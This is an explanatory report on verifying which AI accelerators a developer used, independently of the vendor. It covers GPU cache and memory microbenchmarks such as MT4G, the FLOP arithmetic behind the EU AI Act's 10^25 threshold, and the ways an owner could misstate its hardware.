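# Checking AI accelerators without the vendor's help: hardware measurements as evidence for training-compute accounting

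## Why compute accounting needs to know which chips were used

Compute accounting means working out how much computation a set of chips could have performed and comparing the result with what their owner claims to have run on them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) introduced the term for a narrower task, estimating how much computation a cloud company's customer has used. The arithmetic is the same for a developer that owns its data centre. The purpose is mostly regulatory. Governments have begun to attach legal duties to AI models according to how much computation was used to train them, so someone has to be able to check that figure.

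Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. The largest models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. One common way to estimate the total is from the number of chips used, their type, and how long they ran. The type matters because a chip may do three times as much arithmetic in an hour as one from the previous generation, but most ways of identifying a chip's generation depend on the company that made it.

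Regulators like training compute as a measure for several reasons. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, points out that training compute correlates with what a model can do, that a developer can estimate it before training starts, that it tracks cost, and that outsiders can verify it without seeing proprietary information. The last advantage holds only if outsiders can find out which hardware was used.

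### What is inside an accelerator

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI training. Examples include graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA and AMD, Google's TPUs, and Huawei's Ascend series. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying large matrices, or tables of numbers, and an accelerator does this quickly by performing many multiplications at once.

A GPU spreads work over many near-identical compute blocks called multiprocessors (NVIDIA calls them streaming multiprocessors, and AMD calls them compute units). In a modern NVIDIA accelerator, each multiprocessor contains ordinary arithmetic units and matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. Matrix units are circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix in a single operation, and they account for most of the chip's speed. For the A100, the generation before the H100, NVIDIA lists a peak of 39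 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) on the ordinary units and 312 TFLOP/s on the Tensor Cores, both in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. A chip's peak speed is the number of multiprocessors times the number of operations each can finish per clock cycle times the clock frequency.

The chip can't do that arithmetic until the numbers reach it. Most are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds tens of gigabytes and is mounted beside the compute chip. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move between the two each second. Caches are much smaller, faster stores on the compute chip itself that hold recently used data. Each multiprocessor has its own first-level (L1) cache, and all the multiprocessors share a second-level (L2) cache.

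These quantities often change a lot from one chip generation to the next. Slides from NVIDIA (2021) compare the A100 with the older V100: 108 multiprocessors against 80, 192 kB of combined L1 cache and shared memory per multiprocessor against 128 kB, about 41 MB of L2 cache against 6 MB, and 1,555 GB/s of memory bandwidth against 900 GB/s. These differences matter to a verifier because a program can find roughly where a cache ends by timing its own reads from memory, without relying on the name that the chip's software reports.

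### From chips to FLOP

The formula is a product of four terms:

training FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the workload achieves. It is always below 100% because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. The European Commission (2025) gives the same product as C = N·L·H·U in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

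Suppose a developer runs 10,000 accelerators for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the cluster supplies 7.776 × 10^10 chip-seconds. If the chips are H100s with a peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the total is 7.776 × 10^10 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4, or about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If they are A100s with a peak of 312 TFLOP/s, the same chip-seconds yield about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Chip | Peak, dense BF16 | HBM bandwidth | Total for 10,000 chips, 90 days, 40% |
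|---|---|---|---|
| A100 80GB SXM | 312 TFLOP/s | 2,039 GB/s | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| H100 PCIe | 756 TFLOP/s | 2,000 GB/s | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| H100 SXM | 989 TFLOP/s | 3,350 GB/s | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The most prominent peak rate on a datasheet is usually the wrong one to use. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16, marked with a star. According to another version of the sheet (NVIDIA, 2024), this figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips certain zeros in the matrices, and the rate without it is half as high. The 989 in the table is this lower, "dense" rate. The datasheet also lists 989 as the sparse rate for a different number format. NVIDIA's A100 datasheet gives both the dense rate, 312, and the sparse rate, 624. Using 624 in the formula would double the A100 cluster's estimated compute to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

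The version of the H100 also matters, because NVIDIA sells it as an SXM module and as a PCIe card, and the card's dense peak is about a quarter lower. Peak rate also depends on the number format. The H100 runs FP8, an 8-bit format, at twice its BF16 rate, while the A100 datasheet lists no FP8 rate. The Commission tells providers to count every operation equally whatever its precision, so an FP8 run on the H100 cluster, at the same 40% utilization, would come to about 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

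The table shows that the H100 PCIe and the A100 80GB SXM have the same amount of memory and almost the same memory bandwidth, so a verifier who measured only the memory could not tell them apart. But their peak arithmetic rates differ by a factor of 2.4.

### The EU's threshold

The two totals in the example fall on either side of a legal threshold. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's power to fine providers that breach these duties dates from 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

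The 10^25 threshold may change. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The July 2026 amendment to the Act did not change the threshold (consolidated text, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Raising it would shift the problem to larger clusters but not remove it, because the performance ratio between an H100 and an A100 would stay the same.

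The Commission lets providers choose how to estimate their compute. A provider may track its hardware use and apply the four-term product, using a weighted average of peak rates if the cluster mixes chips. Or it may work from the model's architecture. For many dense language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Either way, the estimate must be accurate within 30% of the reported figure "in the providers' best judgement", and the provider must document its assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission's own example uses rough inputs. For an image model whose published description gives 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s, it assumes a peak of 300 TFLOP/s and 50% utilisation, and gets about 10^23 FLOP.

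A 30% margin is a reasonable allowance for uncertain utilisation, but it can be too small to cover an error about which chip was used. Mistaking an A100 for an H100 changes the total by a factor of 3.2. Even confusing the two H100 versions can exceed the margin. If a provider reports SXM modules but has PCIe cards, the true total is 24% below the reported one, which is within the margin. If it makes the opposite mistake, the true total is 31% above the reported one, just outside the margin.

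A developer could also make a training run appear to fall below the 10^25 threshold by understating utilisation. The A100 cluster would cross the threshold at a little over 41% utilisation, so rounding could put even an honest provider on either side. The H100 cluster would stay below it only if utilisation dropped to 13%, and a developer that had paid for 10,000 H100s would have to explain why it got so little out of them. Once the verifier knows which chips were used, a developer would therefore have to report an implausibly low utilisation to get the same result as misreporting the chip model.

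All these inputs come from the provider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the EU, the UK and the United States and found that all three relied on self-reported compute, with no independent technical way to check it. The US compute-reporting order, issued in 2023, lasted until January 2025. In the EU, the Commission can request information, evaluate models, demand corrective measures and impose fines, but its guidelines do not list chip inspection among those powers.

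As a partial remedy, Erben and colleagues propose requiring both the hardware estimate and the architecture estimate and checking whether they disagree. They would also have providers state the number and type of accelerators when they notify. Comparing the two estimates makes lying harder. For example, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 12.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that passed its H100s off as A100s would also have to cut the declared tokens to about 4 trillion to keep the two estimates consistent. But it could do that, and comparing its declarations would then reveal nothing wrong.

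Cloud records are better evidence, where they exist. Heim and colleagues observe that cloud companies already log hardware configuration and hours for billing, and that customers would find these records very hard to alter. Multiplying the two gives what they call a theoretical compute budget, an upper limit on the compute the customer could have used. But some leading AI firms operate their own data centres or have exclusive arrangements with a cloud company. In those cases, the firm making the claim, or a company close to it, keeps the records, so a verifier has to examine the hardware directly to establish which chips were used.

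### Which way a prover might misstate its hardware

The party that makes a claim about its chips or its training run is the prover, and the party that checks the claim is the verifier. A prover under-declares when it claims less capable hardware than it has, for example by passing H100s off as A100s to keep its declared training compute under 10^25 FLOP. It over-declares when it claims more capable hardware than it has, as a dishonest seller of computing time might. A developer could also over-declare to evade the accounting. If it must account for 10,000 registered H100s, it could present 10,000 less capable chips in their place and run the H100s somewhere else.

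Speed tests catch overstated chip performance more easily than understated performance. A chip cannot exceed its own peak speed, so a good result is evidence that the hardware is at least that capable. A poor result could come from a weak chip, or from a strong one whose owner has lowered the clock, left multiprocessors idle or inserted delays. Compute thresholds create an incentive to understate performance, which is the kind of misreporting that speed tests detect poorly.

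### Three questions about a chip

A verifier inspecting a rack may want to know what class of chip each accelerator is, whether it is the same physical chip as at the last visit, and what it did during the training run. These questions bear on different terms of the formula and need different evidence, though people tend to conflate them as "verification".

A chip's hardware class, such as H100 or A100, determines its peak compute rate. All chips of the same model share a design, so measurements of cache sizes or arithmetic speed can provide evidence of a chip's class.

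A verifier needs to tell individual chips apart to check how many were used and for how long. Otherwise, a prover could show the same thousand accelerators in ten rooms, or bring in one set for the inspection and train on another. Measurements that identify only a chip's model can't detect this, since two H100s should look alike. The verifier needs a serial number it can trust, a seal, or a device fingerprint, which is a measured pattern that distinguishes one chip from others of the same model. Even a perfect fingerprint covers only the chips on show and can't reveal an undeclared second cluster. Erben and colleagues therefore treat undeclared training runs as a separate problem from false figures for declared ones.

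Utilisation depends on what the chip did, and so does the workload to which its operations belonged. Testing an accelerator now does not show what it computed months ago. Heim and colleagues suggest several sources for an "empirical" budget: counters on the chip that tally instructions, traffic to and from memory, traffic between machines, and power draw. They add that even these give an upper bound, because some operations may not have contributed to the workload in question. The legal total is narrower still, because the Commission lets providers leave out evaluations, failed experiments and values that the chips recompute only to save memory, all of which keep the hardware just as busy. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of compute workloads among the field's unsolved problems. How much chip measurements can add to a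 figure for a particular run is a separate question.

### Degrees of independence from the vendor

The vendor can answer all three questions most quickly, and its answers are good enough for many purposes. They are less adequate when the vendor has an interest in the result. Google designs TPUs and trains its own models on them, so the vendor and the prover can be the same company. A state may also be unwilling to trust a chip maker under a rival state's jurisdiction.

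Vendor-independent therefore means not relying on the chip maker's keys, signed reports, private documentation or goodwill. A check can be more or less independent, depending on who wrote the test, whose software runs it, and who holds any keys used to authenticate the result.

The simplest check is to call a function that returns the accelerator's name. The vendor wrote the function and the driver that executes it (the software through which a computer controls the chip), so the verifier gets whatever the vendor's software returns. Vendor attestation is far harder for the prover to forge, because the chip signs a report on its identity and state with a key that the vendor placed in it. But the verifier must, if anything, trust the vendor more, because the signature is reliable only if the vendor made and guarded the key properly.

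On-chip counters fall between the two. They record real activity, and Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses and power. But access is through firmware interfaces, and chipmakers designed the counters for debugging, without considering that an owner might want to falsify the readings. Heim and colleagues also warn that reading the counters may require a vendor tool.

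Some researchers would end the vendor's sole control of the keys and software. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with an auxiliary processor of open-source design. The processor would sign claims such as that a model took less than a stated number of FLOP to train. Anyone could audit the design, and a group of states could jointly set the rules it enforces. The signed claims would show what the accelerators did more directly than any outside measurement. But the system has to be built into the hardware, so it can't be used for accelerators already in data centres, and Ansari rates on-chip metering as still in need of research and development.

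For those, the verifier can write its own test. A microbenchmark is a small program that isolates one property, such as the size of a cache. Its source code can be public and its author can have no tie to the vendor, but it still usually reaches the chip through the vendor's compiler and driver. The verifier also needs something to compare the measurement with, which may be the vendor's datasheet or measurements from a chip whose origin the verifier trusts for other reasons. The 989 in the worked example, for instance, is a figure NVIDIA published, halved according to NVIDIA's own footnote.

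## Measuring caches and memory with microbenchmarks

A program can work out which part of a GPU's memory supplied a value by timing the read, even though it can't inspect the caches directly. The value may come from the L1 cache, the L2 cache or HBM, depending on which holds a copy. On an H100, a read takes about 40 clock cycles from the L1 cache, over 200 from the L2 cache and more than 650 from HBM. These gaps are wide enough to identify the source from the delay alone.

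The standard microbenchmark for caches and memory is the pointer chase, a chain of reads in which each read supplies the address of the next. Mei and Chu (2015), in *Dissecting GPU Memory Hierarchy through Microbenchmarking*, traced the technique to work by Saavedra in 1992. Their version recorded the delay of every read, not just the average as in simpler tests, which let them work out the rule by which a GPU's L1 cache discards old data.

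*MT4G* (Vanecek, Mußbacher and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool of the same name that automates this kind of measurement on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. The team, at the Technical University of Munich, wrote it to help programmers fit their code to a chip's memory, not to check a chip's identity. But it measures most of the memory properties that a verifier would want to know.

### How a pointer chase finds the end of a cache

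GPUs normally hide memory delays by keeping thousands of reads under way at once. A pointer chase prevents this overlap. The program fills an array so that each element holds the position of the next one to read, then reads them in that order. It can't begin a read until the previous one has returned, so it can time each read separately.

To find the size of a cache, MT4G reads through the array twice. The first pass loads the array into the cache and is not timed. On the second pass, the program records the clock time before and after each read. It repeats both passes with larger and larger arrays until the read times jump.

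Suppose a cache holds four numbers and, when full, discards the oldest to make room for a new one. With an array of four numbers, the warm-up leaves all of them in the cache, and every timed read is fast. With an array of five, the fifth number pushes out the first. The timed pass then fetches the first number from further away, which pushes out the second, the next number it reads. This repeats at each step, so every read is slow even though the array is only one number too long.

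The change is more gradual in a real cache. The hardware divides the cache into groups of slots, and each address can go into only one group. An array that is slightly too large overflows a few groups, while data in the other groups stays cached. In slides from November 2025, Vanecek and colleagues show this on one GPU. They timed sixteen reads for each array size, and the fast reads took 38 cycles.

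| Array size (bytes) | Slow reads out of 16 | Delay of the slow reads (cycles) | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 254,976 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 255,232 | 4 | 261–266 | 451 |
| 255,488 | 8 | 261–304 | 704 |
| 255,744 | 12 | 260–306 | 855 |
| 256,000 | 16 | 260–305 | 974 |

The largest array with no slow reads is 254,976 bytes, or 249 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). An array 256 bytes larger produces four slow reads.

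### Finding the jump automatically

A person can see the edge in that table at a glance, but MT4G has to find it automatically, without knowing the cache size in advance. It starts with a 1 KiB array and doubles the size until the array no longer fits in the cache. It then narrows the range with a binary search and tests the remaining sizes in small, even steps. If the results contain outliers, for instance because the edge is too close to the end of the range, it widens the range and measures again.

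Each array size yields a long list of delays, which the tool reduces to a single number:

S_i = √( Σ_j (r_ij − r_min)² )

r_ij is the delay of read j in array i, and r_min is the shortest delay in the whole experiment. The formula subtracts r_min from each delay, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. The last column of the table applies the formula to the delays on the slide. The slide prints much smaller values, which the formula does not produce from those delays. An average would show the change less clearly, because most reads just past the edge are still fast. A maximum would jump at once, but a single stray slow read would also make it jump.

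The tool then looks for the point at which the series of combined values changes. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a statistical test of whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution. The test makes no assumption about the distribution's shape, which suits a tool that has to handle many kinds of cache. MT4G treats every array size as a possible edge and compares the values below it with the values above it. If F(x) is the share of the lower set that is at or below x, and G(x) is the same share for the upper set, the test statistic D is the largest gap between F and G. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when the sets do not overlap at all. The difference is significant if

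D > √( −½ · ln(α/2) · (n + m) / (n · m) )

where n and m are the numbers of arrays in the two sets and α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which would require the square root of a negative number.

The slide lists eight arrays, four on each side of the edge. Splitting them at the edge gives D = 1, against a critical value of 0.96 at α = 5%, so the test finds a change. Moving the split one array lower puts a fast array in the upper set, which reduces D to 0.8. The critical value rises to 0.99, and the test finds no change. Moving the split one array higher leaves D at 1 but also raises the critical value to 0.99, so the evidence is weaker than at the true edge.

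Testing every possible split raises the chance of a false alarm above α, though this matters little when the delay jumps from 38 cycles to 260. MT4G also reports a confidence value with each result. In one example, it put the size of a texture cache, which GPUs use for image data, at 241,920 bytes with a confidence of 0.97. The value reflects how clearly the delays change at that size, not the probability that the chip is the model its owner claims.

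### What else the delays reveal

MT4G finds most of the other properties by varying the same procedure. To measure the delay of a particular cache, it chases pointers through one small array and averages the times. For the L2 cache, it uses a form of the load instruction that skips the L1 cache. The result includes the time spent reading the clock. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran, 2025) puts that time at two cycles on an H100.

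Caches fetch data in blocks, so when a read misses, the neighbouring bytes arrive along with the requested ones. To find the block size, MT4G spaces its reads 4 bytes apart, then 8, then 12 and so on. While the spacing is smaller than the block, some reads are fast because an earlier read has already brought in their data. The smallest spacing at which every read is slow equals the block size, which is 32 bytes for the L1 cache of an H100.

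A cache line is the unit in which the cache makes room for new data. It may hold several of these blocks, and its size is harder to measure. MT4G takes arrays close to or larger than the cache and gradually increases the spacing between reads. When the spacing exceeds one line, the chase skips lines and occupies less of the cache, so the cache appears larger than it is. The results are sometimes ambiguous, so the tool weights them with rules of thumb and assumes that the line size is a power of two.

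MT4G counts the caches in a multiprocessor by testing whether two of its cores share one. The first core fills its cache with an array, the second does the same with another array, and the first then reads its own array again. If those reads are slow, the second array has pushed out the first, so the cores share a cache; if they are fast, each core has its own. A version of this test on a single core shows whether two kinds of memory access, such as ordinary reads and texture reads, use the same physical cache. On AMD GPUs, two or three neighbouring compute units share a small cache for scalar data. MT4G tests every pair of units to find which ones share a cache and which have one to themselves because AMD has disabled their neighbours.

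An L2 cache can consist of several parts, and a single multiprocessor may be able to use only one of them. On NVIDIA GPUs, the tool measures the size of the part that one multiprocessor can use and compares it with the total size, which it gets from vendor software. An A100's 40 MB L2 cache, for example, has two 20 MB parts.

To measure bandwidth, MT4G keeps the memory as busy as possible. It runs as many threads as the chip allows, and each thread loads 16 bytes at a time from a different place. The bandwidth is the amount of data loaded divided by the elapsed time. The tool does this for the main memory and the larger shared caches, but not yet for the L1 cache.

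### Results on ten GPUs

Vanecek and colleagues tested MT4G on seven NVIDIA GPUs, including a V100, an A100 and two versions of the H100, and on AMD's MI100, MI210 and MI300X. The tool contains over 50 microbenchmarks, about 35 for NVIDIA and 15 for AMD. A full run took 6 to 14 minutes on the NVIDIA GPUs and about one minute on the AMD GPUs. On the A100, the L2 tests took 4.5 of the run's 12.25 minutes because the program had to fill the large cache repeatedly.

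The accelerator can't do other work during the tests, since a second program would disturb the timings. But a large developer would lose little computing time. Testing 10,000 accelerators for twelve minutes each would take 2,000 chip-hours, or about 0.01% of a 90-day training run on the same cluster.

Vanecek and colleagues compared their results for an H100 SXM with published figures. The table converts their bandwidths from TiB/s to TB/s, the unit in NVIDIA's datasheets. A TiB is about 10% larger than a TB.

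| H100 property | MT4G | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| L1 cache size | 238 KiB | 256 KB, including scratch memory (NVIDIA) |
| L1 delay | 38 cycles | 30–40 cycles (Jarmusch and colleagues) |
| Parts of the L2 cache | 2 | 2 (NVIDIA) |
| L2 delay | 220 cycles | 273 cycles (Jarmusch and colleagues) |
| L2 read bandwidth | 4.4 TiB/s = 4.8 TB/s | 5.56 TB/s (earlier independent test) |
| HBM delay | 843 cycles | 659 cycles (Jarmusch and colleagues) |
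| HBM read bandwidth | 2.5 TiB/s = 2.7 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s (NVIDIA) |
| HBM write bandwidth | 2.7 TiB/s = 3.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s (NVIDIA) |

The L1 result of 238 KiB is hard to check because NVIDIA's 256 KB figure covers both the L1 cache and the scratch memory, a fast store in the multiprocessor that programs manage directly. Software can divide the space between the two, and the tests ran with a setting that favours the cache. So 256 KB is an upper limit, and 238 KiB is plausible, but no published figure confirms it.

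The measured HBM bandwidths are 18% and 11% below the datasheet values. Some shortfall is normal because a datasheet gives the theoretical maximum. If the timing can be trusted, the 2.7 TB/s read from memory still rules out the H100 PCIe and the A100 80GB, which both peak at about 2 TB/s.

Other bandwidth results agree less well with the reference figures. Vanecek and colleagues report an L2 bandwidth 20% below the earlier test's, but they compare TiB with TB, and the gap is 13% after conversion. On the MI210, they measured 4.6 TB/s from the L2 cache, about a quarter more than the reference of 3.7 TB/s. They measured 1.1 TB/s from its main memory, 31% less than AMD's figure of 1.6 TB/s. They note that they did not tune the tool for any particular chip, so the test itself may cause part of the shortfall.

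Only their L1 cache delay is very close to those in other studies, although they describe all their delays that way. The L2 delay is 19% shorter than the reference and the HBM delay is 28% longer. One likely reason is that Jarmusch and colleagues tested the PCIe card, which has an older type of HBM than the SXM module. To compare delays, a verifier would need reference measurements from the same version of the chip, preferably made with the same program.

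The paper reports that its results for properties with discrete values, such as line size or the number of caches, always match the references, but its table contains two exceptions. MT4G found 128-byte lines in both the L1 and L2 caches of the H100, while the references give 32 bytes for L1 and 64 for L2. Those reference values come from a study of the much older V100. NVIDIA may have changed the design since then, in which case the V100 values can't confirm the H100 measurements.

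A few benchmarks failed. On NVIDIA GPUs, the tool could not measure the size of one of the caches for constant memory, which stores values that don't change while a program runs. Programs can't create an array larger than 64 KiB in that memory, and the cache is apparently larger than that, so the tool reported a confidence of zero. The researchers could access the MI300X only through a virtual machine, which prevented them from testing which compute units share a cache. A verifier who rents an accelerator from a cloud company could have the same problem.

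Two tests failed on the Quadro P6000, the oldest of the ten GPUs. MT4G could not run a thread on one part of the multiprocessor, so it could not count the L1 caches. It also sometimes reported that the L1 cache and the constant cache were the same when they were separate. Vanecek and colleagues include this among failures that they say gave no result or zero confidence, "not a wrong result", but reporting two separate caches as one is a wrong result.

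### From Volta to Blackwell

Before MT4G, most of this knowledge came from researchers who analyzed one chip design at a time. Jia and colleagues did this for NVIDIA's Volta generation, which includes the V100, in 2018 and for its Turing generation in 2019. Luo and colleagues did it in 2025 for Hopper, the generation of the H100. MT4G borrows benchmarks from this kind of work and uses the published values as references. But the work is done by hand for each design, and Vanecek and colleagues note that there is less of it for AMD. A verifier therefore has no independent reference values for a new generation until someone measures it.

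Vanecek and colleagues had no access to a GPU from Blackwell, NVIDIA's successor to Hopper. Two other 2025 studies, both from the University of Delaware, covered Blackwell.

Jarmusch and colleagues compared a Blackwell gaming card, the RTX 5080, with an H100 PCIe. Their pointer chase found the L1 boundary near 128 KB on the RTX 5080 and near 256 KB on the H100. L2 latency was 358 cycles on the RTX 5080 and 273 on the H100. The H100's L2 latency rose to about 508 cycles once the array reached 31 MB, which is consistent with a cache split into two parts. The RTX 5080 has a single 65 MB L2 cache, and its latency stayed level up to larger array sizes.

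The microbenchmarks also timed arithmetic. Each multiprocessor of the H100 has 64 units for FP64, a 64-bit number format that scientific simulations need, while the RTX 5080 has two. When each FP64 operation had to wait for the previous one's result, it took about 8 cycles on the H100 and 64 on the RTX 5080. The RTX 5080's matrix units also accept FP4 and FP6, which are four-bit and six-bit formats. Instructions that use these formats produce an error on an H100.

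Some of their numbers are wrong, however. They report 0.233 TFLOP/s for multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices on the RTX 5080. That takes about 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP, and their run lasted 4.71 milliseconds, so the rate was 233 TFLOP/s. Everything in that table seems to be too low by a factor of 1,000. They also report reading 15.8 TB/s from the H100's main memory, nearly eight times the peak on NVIDIA's datasheet, so most of the data probably came from a cache.

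*Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) tests hardware closer to what a verifier would encounter, because it covers the B200, a Blackwell accelerator for data centres. It compares the B200 with the H200, a Hopper chip, and measures two pieces of hardware that Hopper lacks. One is tensor memory, a 256 KB store in each multiprocessor that serves only the matrix units. The other is a decompression circuit, whose output ranged from about 84 GB/s for the gzip format to 539 GB/s for the fastest format tested.

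They also measured how long a single matrix instruction takes by making each instruction wait for the result of the one before, as a pointer chase does with reads. On Hopper the delay grew from 32 to 128 cycles as the matrix blocks grew wider, while on the B200 it stayed between 11.0 and 11.4 cycles regardless of block size. Even an imprecise test can easily detect a difference that large.

Their throughput figures need more caution. One table gives the B200's BF16 rate as 481.6 TFLOP/s and another gives 1,926.4, exactly four times as much. The H200's figure of 1,513.5 TFLOP/s is about 50% higher than the dense peak NVIDIA lists for the H100 SXM, a chip of the same generation. Reference values for compute accounting based on these figures could be off by more than the EU's 30% margin.

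### The missing measurement: arithmetic speed

The formula for training compute uses each chip's peak FLOP/s, but MT4G does not measure FLOP/s or test the matrix units. Vanecek and colleagues listed both as future work in November 2025.

A verifier who has only MT4G's results must therefore find the chip's peak rate indirectly, by identifying the model from its caches and memory and then looking up the rate in the vendor's datasheet. This assumes that a chip with an H100's caches also has an H100's matrix units, all of them working. The assumption is reasonable for a standard product from a known vendor, but harder to defend for a chip that the maker has altered for a particular market or customer.

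Arithmetic speed is not hard to measure. *gpu_benchmark*, a small program by mag-, times matrix multiplications. It repeats each one 100 times, clears the L2 cache between runs so that leftover data can't speed up the next run, and reports the median. The result is the speed the chip achieved, which is a lower bound on its peak.

The choice of test strongly affects how close that bound comes to the peak. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran report that their B200 reached 96% or more of its theoretical rate in every format. In the earlier Delaware study, the H100 PCIe reached 887 TFLOP/s in FP8 after correction for the factor of 1,000. That is about 59% of the card's dense peak, even though the researchers used NVIDIA's own matrix library. A verifier who took 887 TFLOP/s as the peak would underestimate it by about two fifths.

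MT4G is also limited to NVIDIA GPUs and AMD's data-centre line, so it can't test Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips. Independent measurements of such chips have lagged behind. The research firm SemiAnalysis has benchmarked Blackwell's matrix units, but described tests of TPUs and Amazon's Trainium accelerators as still planned.

### Accuracy on honest machines

Vanecek and colleagues validated their tool on ten GPUs whose models they knew and which nobody was trying to disguise. The results are evidence that the tool measures such GPUs reasonably well. The researchers did not test whether someone could identify a chip from the measurements alone. They also did not run the tool on many copies of one model, so the paper does not show how much results vary between copies. They did test two H100s, but these were different versions with different amounts of memory.

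To make a weak chip look strong, its owner would have to falsify the timings or the tool's output, which is possible because both pass through software on the owner's machine. Making a strong chip look weaker can be much simpler. The division between L1 cache and scratch memory is an ordinary software setting, and if the owner shifts it towards scratch memory, the same benchmark will measure a smaller cache.

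Multi-Instance GPU, a feature of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, lets an owner split one accelerator into several smaller ones, each with its own share of the multiprocessors, cache and memory. On an A100, one setting provides four of the seven compute slices, 20 GB of memory and 20 MB of L2 cache. Vanecek and colleagues ran a read test from a single core, first on the whole A100 and then with this setting, and found no difference in speed at any array size. One multiprocessor can use only half of the chip's L2 cache in either case, so the test did not detect that three sevenths of the chip's compute was missing.

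## How vendor software enters an independent measurement

MT4G is open source and comes from a university, but running it on an NVIDIA or AMD GPU requires software from the company that made the GPU. That software loads the test onto the chip and supplies some of the numbers in the final report. MT4G works out measured values by timing the chip and gets reported values by calling the vendor's software. A verifier has no more reason to trust a reported value than the product name on the packaging.

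### From source code to result

Vanecek and colleagues wrote their tests in HIP, AMD's language for programs that can run on AMD or NVIDIA GPUs. For an AMD GPU, the open-source compiler LLVM translates the tests into the chip's native instructions, which AMD documents. For an NVIDIA GPU, NVIDIA's compiler, nvcc, first translates them into PTX, a publicly documented intermediate language. Another NVIDIA program, ptxas, then converts the PTX into SASS, the instructions the GPU executes. ptxas is closed-source, and NVIDIA does not fully document SASS.

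A compiler can spoil a timing test by reordering instructions or deleting ones that seem to have no effect. To prevent this, MT4G uses PTX or AMD's assembly language for the critical lines. On NVIDIA GPUs, those lines can still be changed by ptxas, the NVIDIA program that translates PTX into machine code.

In December 2025 the blogger maknee showed in *Maybe consider putting "cutlass" in your CUDA/Triton kernels* that ptxas optimises a program differently if its name contains "cutlass", the name of NVIDIA's own library of matrix routines. Two copies of a program whose PTX differed only in the name compiled to different machine code. Without "cutlass" in the name, one sample matrix multiplication ran 20% slower, other programs hardly changed, and some ran faster. A verifier who compares arithmetic speeds therefore has to use the same version of ptxas and the same program name each time.

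Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran wrote their B200 tests in PTX and then checked how ptxas had translated them. A verifier could write and check its tests in the same way before an inspection and bring only the finished machine code, so the tests would not depend on the prover's copy of the compiler.

The prover's driver is harder to avoid because it loads the machine code, reserves memory and starts the test. Firmware, the vendor's software on the card, controls the clock speed and power limit while the test runs.

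Most of MT4G's tests measure time with a cycle counter on the chip, but the bandwidth tests use timers in the vendor's runtime software. To fill the chip with work, the bandwidth tests also multiply the number of multiprocessors by the number of thread groups each can hold, and they get both numbers from vendor software. If that software understated the number of multiprocessors, the test would start too little work and might measure too low a bandwidth.

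A verifier can check the timers by repeating a test for several seconds and timing the whole run on a separate device. If the chip's counter advances by 17 billion cycles in ten seconds, the chip ran at an average of 1.7 GHz.

The host computer's CPU analyses the delays and writes the report. Vanecek and colleagues expect the same GPU and compiler to give comparable results with a different CPU, but say confirming this would take more experiments. Their two H100s also ran different driver versions, so a verifier who uses their results as reference values should record the software as well as the chip.

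### Which of MT4G's results are measurements

| Property | NVIDIA GPUs | AMD GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, clock rate, number of multiprocessors | Reported | Reported |
| Cores per multiprocessor | Lookup table | Lookup table |
| L1 cache size and line size | Measured | Measured |
| L2 cache size | Total reported, one part measured | Reported |
| L2 line size | Measured | Reported |
| Scratch memory size | Reported | Reported |
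| Main memory size | Reported | Reported |
| Delays of L1, L2 and main memory | Measured | Measured |
| Bandwidth of L2 and main memory | Measured | Measured |

MT4G includes a lookup table that lists the number of cores per multiprocessor for each chip design. To use the table, the program must first identify the design it is running on, and it relies on the vendor's software to do so.

For the H100, MT4G's output matches NVIDIA's white paper exactly on three sizes: 50 MB of L2 cache, 228 KiB of scratch memory and 80 GB of main memory. But MT4G obtained all three through NVIDIA's software, so the match shows only that the software is consistent with the white paper.

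MT4G calculates the number of L2 parts from m, its measurement of the part that one multiprocessor can use, and T, the total size reported by NVIDIA's software. It finds the whole number k for which T/k is closest to m, and reports k parts of size T/k. For example, if it measured 19 MB on an A100 and the software gave a total of 40 MB, k would be 2 and MT4G would report two parts of 20 MB each.

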